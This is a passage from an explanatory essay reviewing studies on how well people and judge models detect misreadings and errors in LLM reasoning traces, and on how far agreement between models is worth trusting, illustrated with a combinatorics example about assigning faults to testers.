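| Direct answer, with no request for reasoning | 96.2% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 91.7% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 93.5% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 95.8% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| A series of smaller problems | 92.3% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| A stored template, filled in | 96.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

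The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. Together, the six participants noticed 163 of 173 planted errors (94%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 227 sound solutions (14%). Lim and colleagues don't report detection separately for wrong premises, the errors most like misreadings.

The 94% probably overstates how well people notice errors, because the solutions were only about four steps long and participants who saw the same problem six times could compare a flawed version with a sound one. Noticing that something is wrong is also easier than finding out what. Participants picked the right step for 109 of the 173 errors (63%), and both the right step and the right kind of error for only 43 (25%). The manager would need to know the kind of error, because an arithmetic slip can be fixed by recalculating, while a wrong premise requires a clearer question.

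### Formats that people like and formats that help

The format with a plan won the most votes for overall usefulness, but participants were better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The series of smaller problems had the highest false-alarm rate, even though more participants chose it than any other format as the one that helped them evaluate a solution critically.

Lim and colleagues suggest that structure makes reasoning look easier to inspect without showing which steps matter. A plan shows how the solution is organised, which is reassuring, but the reader still has to examine individual claims to find an error. Participants also agreed less about which step was most important in the planned, divided and template formats than in the plain one. Another possible reason is that an assumption may appear in both the plan and its execution. A reader could then notice a problem but choose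 the wrong one of the two places, which would fit the plan format's figures of 96% noticed and 57% located.

The study didn't test either explanation. Each format came from a different prompt, so the solutions also differed in length and wording. The false-alarm rates rest on very few cases. Plain reasoning had 2 false alarms in 26 sound solutions and the series of smaller problems had 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning (21 of 22) and the plan (12 of 21) is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

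Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that a more structured layout helped. They assigned each of 125 undergraduates to one of four layouts. Each student judged ten explanations of school word problems, each four to seven steps long. One explanation was sound, and the other nine each had a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong unit or a missing step.

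| Layout | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text in steps, with navigation buttons | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Steps written like a program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Steps drawn as a graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Nine in ten explanations were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Each student saw only one sound explanation, so the scores also reveal little about false alarms. A score of 73.5% could correspond to a hit rate anywhere from 71% to 82%, depending on how many students rejected the sound explanation. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, locating the error and response time, which is hard to believe for three different measures. The separate comparisons with plain text do differ across these measures.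 Students did better with all three interactive layouts than with plain text on accuracy and on finding the faulty step, but none of the differences in time was statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning appeared on the screen, whereas the formats in the other study changed what GPT-5 wrote. All three interactive layouts put the question and a summary of its key quantities next to the reasoning, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. This should help users check how the model read the question, since they have to compare the reasoning with the question repeatedly. The manager can get some of the benefit by keeping the question and the list of intended conditions in view while reading the trace.

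### Missing steps and agreeable answers

Some errors are much harder to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered the reasoning in most cases by removing a step that the verdict depended on, making one step contradict another, or adding an invented detail.

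Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

Moral judgments are very different from counting problems, but the result for missing steps is still worrying. The invented trace that ends in kⁿ includes the condition that every tester gets at least one fault, but the model never uses it. Nothing written in the trace looks odd, so the manager has to notice that a step is missing. By contrast, the manager can point to the sentence "I'll assume the faults are interchangeable". Park and colleagues add that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Some of the responses counted as misses may therefore have been reasonable judgments.

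People who agreed with the model's verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29), and so did those who trusted the model more (−0.45). Finding an error could itself lower agreement, and participants answered the question about errors first, so the first correlation doesn't show that agreement makes people careless.

The stronger evidence is in an appendix. The researchers also varied the verdict, so that half the explanations ended with the benchmark annotators' judgment and half with the opposite one.

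| | Expected verdict | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction reported | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail reported | 51% | 78% |
| Missing step reported | 31% | 48% |
| False alarm on a sound explanation | 4% | 27% |

Participants caught more errors when the verdict was the opposite of the expected one, but they also raised more false alarms. For contradictions, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 51 percentage points with the expected verdict and by 55 with the opposite one. People who dislike a verdict seem more willing to report an error, but not much better at telling flawed from sound reasoning.

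A manager who has no idea what the formula should be has no reason to like or dislike the answer, but one who half expects C(n−1, k−1) and receives it is in much the same position as a participant who saw the expected verdict. An answer that matches the manager's guess is therefore a reason to read the trace more carefully.

Confident wording also made people less critical. Park and colleagues rewrote the explanations in different tones, and participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, which used phrases such as "without doubt". These figures appear to combine flawed and sound explanations, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the result fits the earlier worry that a manager will accept stars and bars because it is described as "standard" in the trace.

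Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation (4.08 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the error agreed less, averaging 3.30.

### Full traces and the model's own mistakes

In the study closest to real use, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates the full traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, including four wrong ones that the model itself had produced, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

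The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other groups also saw either the trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so the published accuracy figures give both rates.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
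| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| Full trace | 45% | 24% |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative". "Persuasive" is fair, since people who saw the trace accepted more answers overall, but "not informative" is too strong. The gap between hits and false alarms was 21 percentage points with the trace, compared with 8 with the answer alone. It was also 21 with the arguments for and against, which the paper recommends.

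But the trace helped only by making people more confident in right answers. It didn't help them reject wrong ones, which a user checking for a misreading needs to do. The summary did no better. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of a few points means little, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

Probably few participants read the traces in full, since the whole session was meant to take about 20 minutes. In Li and colleagues' sample, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 9,250 tokens per competition problem, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. If the exam traces were anywhere near that long, participants can only have skimmed them. Many users probably skim traces too, so this may make the result more realistic.

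The wrong answers in this study could also come from any kind of mistake. Someone who can't solve a physics problem is unlikely to find a flaw deep in the derivation, but might still notice that the model had misread the question. Palod and colleagues report that traces and summaries seemed most helpful when participants felt familiar with the problem. This is mildly encouraging for someone who posed the problem, although they may know what it means without knowing how to solve it.

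### Judging which steps matter

A user who finds an assumption in the trace will want to know whether the answer depends on it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones.

One study used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 easy school problems. It deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw part of a trace and had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced the last one.

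Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. When at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. People with a scientific background did no better than others, nor did people who spent longer on a question. Average accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen-3's.

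One of the questions suggests why the scores were so low. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly distance. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is an obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". It didn't need the earlier mention of 60 metres, presumably because the figure was also in the question.

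The test therefore measures what changes the model's next sentence, and that change may not affect the answer. A condition that appears twice can seem unimportant because deleting only one mention changes nothing. So the 29% doesn't mean that people misunderstand a trace's description of the problem. They may still be able to tell that the model took the faults to be identical.

Users shouldn't trust their sense of which line of the trace affected the answer, so they have one more reason to clarify the question instead of disputing a particular line.

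People don't agree with each other about the important steps either. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement among participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How these studies differ from real use

In three of the five studies, people read something much shorter and tidier than a trace. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the GPT-5 texts were worked solutions of about four steps. The interactive layouts and the moral scenarios also used short explanations without false starts. A trace may contain several readings that the model dropped, and the user has to work out which reading it kept. This probably lowers the hit rate, and it may also raise the false-alarm rate because an abandoned reading can look like a misreading.

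Participants also knew they were looking for errors, and errors were common. Half the exam answers were wrong, and so were nine in ten of the explanations in the layout study. A manager who has read twenty traces without finding an error is likely to read the next one less carefully.

The biggest difference is that the participants hadn't posed the problems, so they could compare the reasoning only with the question as written. If the question doesn't say whether the faults are distinct, a trace that treats them as identical still fits the wording, and an outsider has no reason to object. The manager, who has numbered bug reports to hand out, may see the problem at once. The studies could therefore underestimate how well the user would spot misreadings that the wording allows.

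But the person who posed the problem may also overlook something an outsider would notice. The manager knows that every fault needs a tester and may not notice that this condition is missing from the question. If it is missing from the trace too, the manager may supply it without thinking and believe that the model did the same, whereas someone else reading the question might ask about it. And if the manager has never considered whether swapping two testers matters, they will see nothing wrong with a line in the trace that assumes either answer.

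To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to show people reasoning traces for questions those people had written, including some the model had misread, without telling them how many. None of these five studies did that.

### What a clean check is worth

A check is clean if the user reads the trace and finds no misreading. How reassuring a clean check is depends on the user's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and on how often the model misreads questions.

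Suppose, for illustration, that the model misreads 10% of the manager's questions, and that the manager notices 60% of these misreadings but also wrongly suspects a misreading in 10% of the other questions.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model misreads 100. The manager notices 60 of these and misses 40. The model reads the other 900 as intended, and the manager wrongly objects to 90 of them and accepts 810. The manager therefore accepts 850 traces in total, of which 40 (4.7%) contain a misreading. The manager objects to the other 150 and is right about 60 of them (40%).

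In general, if p is the share of questions misread, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

- the chance of a misreading after a clean check is p(1−h) / [p(1−h) + (1−p)(1−f)]
- the chance of a misreading after an alarm is ph / [ph + (1−p)f]

If the manager's hit rate is 30% instead of 60%, 70 of the 880 clean checks are missed misreadings. The chance of a misreading after a clean check is then 8.0%, only slightly below the 10% before reading anything. A careful reader could easily have a 30% hit rate. If half of all misreadings leave no sign in the text, someone who notices 60% of the visible ones catches 30% overall.

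The next table uses measured rates where a study gives both. The 10% is still an assumption, and the hits are errors in general.

| Source of the rates | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misread after a clean check | Misread after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, plain step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 8% | 1.0% | 57% |
| Park and colleagues, contradictions | 69% | 16% | 3.9% | 33% |
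| Park and colleagues, missing steps | 39% | 16% | 7.4% | 22% |
| Palod and colleagues, full trace | 45% | 24% | 7.5% | 17% |
| Palod and colleagues, answer alone | 47% | 39% | 8.9% | 12% |

The first row is for solutions of about four steps, so it is probably close to the best a reader can do. The last two rows suggest that people who skim a long trace for a problem they can't solve gain very little, since the chance of a misreading falls only from 8.9% to 7.5%. A user who uses a list of conditions to check only how the model read the problem should do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

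The chance that the model has misread a question despite a clean check also depends heavily on how often it misreads questions. If the check still catches 60% of misreadings and wrongly flags 10% of correct readings, that chance is 0.9% for a model that misreads 2% of questions and 16% for one that misreads 30%. A clean check is therefore least reassuring for vaguely worded questions, where misreadings are likely to be most common.

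In most of these cases an alarm is more likely to be false than true, but clarifying a question takes so little effort that it is worth being quick to object. Suppose a more suspicious manager notices 80% of misreadings and raises false alarms on 30% of the other questions. The chance of a misreading when the check raises no alarm falls from 4.7% to 3.1%, while the number of questions to clarify rises from 150 to 350 in every 1,000. The extra clarification is worthwhile if a wrong formula would be expensive, but probably not if the manager is only curious.

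## Using one model's trace to check another model's answer

Suppose the manager has a formula from a model whose reasoning is hidden and wants to know which problem the formula solves. They might find out by putting the same question to a model with a visible trace and using that trace to interpret the first model's answer. They could also cross-check by asking several models and comparing their readings of the problem and their formulas, or show one model's solution to another and ask whether it is right.

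Jones describes none of these. He doesn't say that he uses DeepSeek's or Kimi's traces to make sense of answers from ChatGPT or Grok.

### Borrowing a trace

Model A's trace is evidence only of how A read the problem, but it can help explain model B's answer if A's reading leads to the same result. Suppose B answers C(n−1, k−1) without explanation, and A's trace reaches the same formula by treating the faults as identical and the testers as distinct. B's formula then solves the problem as A read it. B may have read the faults as distinct and made a mistake, but the formula is wrong for the manager either way.

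A matching number is weaker evidence of a shared reading than a matching formula. With two faults and two testers, for instance, A and B could both answer 1 while reading the question differently. The manager should ask both models about a case where the readings give different answers, such as three faults and two testers. A's reading explains B's answer only if it also leads to B's number in that case.

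If the answers differ, a reading that A rejected might explain B's answer. Suppose A considers S(n,k) in its trace, then decides that the testers are distinct and answers k!·S(n,k), while B answers S(n,k). The manager can see from the reading A rejected that B's formula fits interchangeable testers. Asking A "which readings of my question would give S(n,k)?" might get the same information faster.

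Accounts of people using traces this way are hard to find. The nearest experiment instead tests what happens when one model receives another's trace. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took traces from five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, removed any stated answers, and inserted each trace into the other models in place of their own reasoning. The models had to calculate clinical values from patients' notes. They agreed on 25% of answers at baseline and on as many as 66% when they shared a trace, though some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the questions right with its own trace, but only 24% with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

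The manager should therefore not paste A's trace into the conversation with B and ask whether B reasoned the same way. B may follow the trace it was given, and its reply would then be weak evidence of how it reached its original answer.

### Equal and different formulas

Two models that give different formulas may still agree. One might answer k!·S(n,k) and the other

kⁿ − C(k,1)(k−1)ⁿ + C(k,2)(k−2)ⁿ − …

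The second formula starts with every possible assignment, subtracts those that leave out a tester, and then corrects for subtracting some of them more than once. The two formulas are equal for all n and k, though a manager could easily think they answer different questions.

| Formula | 4 faults, 2 testers | 4 faults, 3 testers | Compared with k!·S(n,k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k!·S(n,k) | 14 | 36 | |
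| The alternating sum | 14 | 36 | Equivalent |
| S(n,k) | 7 | 6 | Right for interchangeable testers |
| kⁿ − k | 14 | 78 | Wrong for three or more testers |

The manager can tell from the numbers that two formulas differ, but not always why. A model that answers S(n,k) may have treated the testers as interchangeable, or it may have treated them as distinct and forgotten the factor of k!. If both models show their traces, the manager can look for the first point where the traces differ. The models may have interpreted the question differently, or they may differ only in how they calculated the answer.

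For a vaguely worded question, disagreement can be the most useful result, because it may reveal a choice that the manager didn't know they had to make. Agreement shows only that the models arrived at the same formula. If both treat the faults as identical, both will give C(n−1, k−1), whether or not that formula suits the manager's question.

### Four chatbots with the same formula

In 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong asked ten chatbots for a formula that converts a correlation r into a probability p. The formula had to give p = 1 when r = 1, p = 1/n when r = 0, and p = 0 when r = −1. The user didn't say what event the probability referred to, though 1/n suggests a random choice among n options.

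GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 gave a working formula straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so after the user explained that the function should be non-linear and monotonic (in this case, always increasing). Four others failed, and the user stopped the remaining two because they took too long. All four successful chatbots gave some version of

p(r) = ((r + 1)/2)^(log₂ n)

This meets the conditions. The fraction (r + 1)/2 is 1 when r is 1, and 0 when r is −1. When r is 0 it is ½, and raising ½ to the power log₂ n gives 1/n.

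But the user had found a different formula years earlier:

p(r) = nʳ(r + 1)/(2ʳn)

It also gives 1, 1/n and 0 at the three points. With n = 2, both formulas reduce to (r + 1)/2, but with n = 8 and r = 0.5, the chatbots' formula gives about 0.42 and the user's gives 0.375. Both always increase if n is at least 2, so requiring a monotonic function doesn't rule out either. Any weighted average of the two also works, so infinitely many functions meet the conditions.

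The four chatbots therefore agreed on something that the question left open. They may share a default, since the simplest approach is probably to rescale r to run from 0 to 1 and then choose a suitable power. The user was happy with the result and thought it more elegant than the older formula.

However, someone who needed the probability of a particular event could have been misled. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation r, the probability that both are above their averages or both are below is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This formula meets the three conditions for n = 2, but at r = 0.5 it gives 66.7%, whereas the chatbots' formula gives 75%. Such a user would not have noticed the problem from four matching answers, but might have from a trace containing a line like "I need a function through these three points", because a model that is only fitting a curve isn't working out the probability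 of an event.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each misread 10% of the manager's questions, each question has only one possible misreading, and both models always derive their formulas correctly. Then they will agree when both read the question as intended or both misread it.

If the models misread questions independently, both misread 10% × 10% = 1% of them and both read 81% as intended. They agree on 82%, so when they agree, the chance that they have misread the question is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

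Suppose that two models misread the same 8% of questions in the same way, and each misreads another 2% alone. Both read the remaining 88% as intended, so they agree on 96%. When they agree, the chance that they have misread the question is 8/96, or 8.3%, which is little better than the 10% for one model.

In either case, the first model misreads 100 out of 1,000 questions. The independent second model disagrees with it on 90 of those, and the similar one on only 20. In general, if each model misreads a share p of questions and both misread a share q, the chance that they have misread a question they agree on is q/(1 − 2p + 2q).

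Agreement is stronger evidence if a question has several possible misreadings, because two models that both misread it may do so differently. It is also stronger evidence if the models sometimes make mistakes in their derivations, since unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same formula. A cross-check therefore works well against random errors, but it is weakest where one wrong reading is much more natural than the others.

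### How often models make the same mistakes

It is unrealistic to assume that different models make errors independently. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solve the same benchmark problems without seeing each other's work. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail on the same problems. It averaged 0.47 for models from different families, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model.

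If misreadings were correlated to the same degree, agreement between two models that each misread 10% of questions would be worth the following.

| How the second answer is produced | Correlation | Misread after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent model | 0 | 1.2% |
| Model from another family | 0.47 | 5.8% |
| Model from the same family | 0.52 | 6.2% |
| Same model, asked again | 0.68 | 7.6% |

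On this estimate, a model from another family is a better cross-check than asking the same model again, but the difference is fairly small.

Liu's results for mathematics are more encouraging than the correlations suggest, because models that were wrong often gave different wrong answers. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. They gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of the problems. Liu describes this rate as near zero on mathematics, but it was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. That is higher than the 3.0% on GPQA, which Liu attributes to shared scientific misconceptions.

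The shared errors on GPQA resemble misreadings. Liu found that every model applied the same convention, for example by giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. When all four models agreed on a GPQA question, they were right only 76.9% of the time. The manager's question seems closer to these cases than to a carefully worded competition problem, because the models have to guess a convention.

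*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger comparison, found a lot of overlap in models' wrong answers. It used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with about 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

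Multiple-choice questions limit the possible wrong answers, which makes models more likely to give the same one, so these figures may be too high for formulas in general. But a question with three or four plausible readings is similar, because models that misread it have only a few wrong readings to choose from.

Strong models still seem to make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had a mean correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The mean correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A less similar model could therefore provide more useful disagreement than another leading model, although its own mistakes will also cause more false alarms.

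Asking many more models doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.591 between different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates. The average of N answers with error correlation ρ is about as reliable as the average of N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent answers, so at ρ = 0.591, averaging 30 answers is equivalent to averaging about 1.65 independent ones.

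These studies count errors of any kind, so the correlation for misreadings alone could be lower or higher. It may well be higher when the problem's wording causes the misreading, because every model receives the same wording.

### Models as judges of solutions

A judge is a model that assesses someone else's solution. A reliable judge would save the manager a lot of reading, but results for mathematics in 2025 were poor. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models incorrect student solutions and asked them to find the first wrong step.

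| | School word problems | Harder problems from MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18% | 10% |
| Best model, without a reference solution | 55% | 43% |
| Best model, with a reference solution | 64% | 50% |

The models were told that each solution contained an error, so the test measured how well they could locate errors but not how often they would notice one unprompted. Being able to solve the problem helped little. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 83% of the school problems but located only 45% of the errors in them, and only 30% when it was also given the reference solution.

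Stronger models also accepted wrong proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes GPT-5 grading 48 wrong attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven of them. It still accepted some wrong proofs when it was given a correct solution or when the grade was decided by a majority vote of five judgments.

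*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test from that year. Experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems, and seven models then graded the same proofs. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as good as GPT-5.2 Pro at rejecting flawed proofs but also rejected 12.3% of the sound ones.

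The overall pass rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro rejected about 9% of sound proofs. If it detected misreadings as well as it detected flawed proofs, and the model being judged misread 10% of questions, 4.4% of the answers it accepted would contain a misreading. It would then do about as well as a manager who notices 60% of misreadings and wrongly objects to 10% of the other traces.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that cheap models grade about as well as expensive ones when they have a marking scheme. Removing the detailed criteria from the scheme made no measurable difference as long as the official answer remained, but without that answer the grades became unreliable and too high. An official answer also settles which problem the solution should solve. The manager has no such answer to give the judge, so the judge has to interpret the question for itself.

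### When the mistake is a misreading

Few tests of judges separate misreadings from other errors, though Srivatsa and colleagues come close. In their school problems, "misunderstanding of a question" was the most common type of error, at 28.64% of the 1,002 solutions. The models tended to locate these errors later than they occurred, whereas they placed calculation errors too early about as often as too late. A step that follows from a misreading can look correct on its own, so a judge may not notice the error until a later result seems odd.

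Gonzalez and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the models writing proofs for a problem about arbitrary graphs assumed that the graph was finite, making the problem easier. Human graders took off half the marks or more for such assumptions. They also penalised missing assumptions and false premises in general, while the judges often gave partial credit to persuasively presented proofs.

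Some judges receive the intended problem along with the solution. When MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, gives models false statements to prove, its judge gets both the false statement and the true one it came from (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The judge decides whether the tested model reinterpreted a concept without saying so, and extracts the exact statement that the model proved, which is worth doing for any solution. Petrov and colleagues sorted responses to false statements in a similar way and found that their judge usually agreed with people. But a judge with the original statement has a much easier task than one that sees only the manager's ambiguous sentence.

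*Lean-GAP* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to compare formal Lean statements with the graduate algebra problems they are meant to express. The judge checks the mathematical objects, hypotheses, conclusion and logical structure, and whether a specific object has become an arbitrary one. It looks for misreadings such as a reversed quantifier, the wrong group or a weakened condition. Nobody calibrated its scores against expert reviews, so they are useful for ranking models but don't show how many misreadings the judge missed.

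A judge will probably miss a misreading that it shares. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever that model had made the same mistake. If a judge also treats the faults as identical, it will find the derivation of C(n−1, k−1) sound and approve it.

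ProofCouncil's critic has the same weakness. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that detecting a misinterpretation currently requires an expert who knows what the problem was supposed to mean. The manager is that expert for their own question.

### Getting the judge's reading first

A judge model that would have read the question as intended may interpret it differently after seeing another solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares judges that grade physics answers with no reference solution, a correct one or a false one. The average grading error was between 0.04 and 0.12 with no solution or a correct one, but rose to between 0.29 and 0.60 with a false one. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so this weakness isn't limited to small models.

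The manager doesn't present the solution as an official reference, so the effect may be smaller. But even irrelevant information can influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges saw a low, randomly chosen score from a supposed earlier review, and concludes that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

It is therefore better to give the judge only the question at first, in a new conversation. The manager asks what the question means, which assumptions the judge has to make, and how many assignments it would count for three faults and two testers. Suppose the judge answers 6. The manager then shows it the solution with C(n−1, k−1), which gives 2 for the same case. The judge has already treated the faults and testers as distinct, so the two answers clearly differ before the solution's argument can influence it. If the manager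 shows the solution first, the judge reads that the faults are interchangeable "since only the workload matters", which sounds reasonable, and may then check only the algebra.

A new conversation also removes the influence of earlier exchanges. In ProofCouncil, a critic with the history of previous rounds accepted versions of one incomplete proof seven times, while a critic without that history rejected all of them. The proof was incomplete rather than based on a misreading, but a judge that has already discussed a reading with the manager could come to accept it in the same way.

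Having the second model solve the problem may be more useful than having it grade a solution. Liu compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. On the 2024 AIME, choosing by Qwen's scores for its own solutions gave the correct answer to 30.0% of problems, while choosing by the answers that a panel of different models had reached separately gave the correct answer to 56.7%. On MATH-500, the panel method scored 96.6%, slightly better than the 92.8% to 95.6% scored by four models trained to assess solutions, even though those models read the full reasoning and the panel method compared only final answers. Part of the gain on the AIME may come from stronger models in the panel, but different models also beat repeated attempts by one model when Liu matched them for accuracy.

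Neither a blind reading nor a separate solution helps if both models share the same mistaken default interpretation of the question. The manager can avoid this problem by giving the judge a list of the intended conditions and asking whether the solution satisfies each one, so the judge doesn't have to guess what the question means. Adding the list to the original question and asking again is usually simpler, but the judge is more useful when the existing solution would take a long time to replace, as with a proof of several pages.
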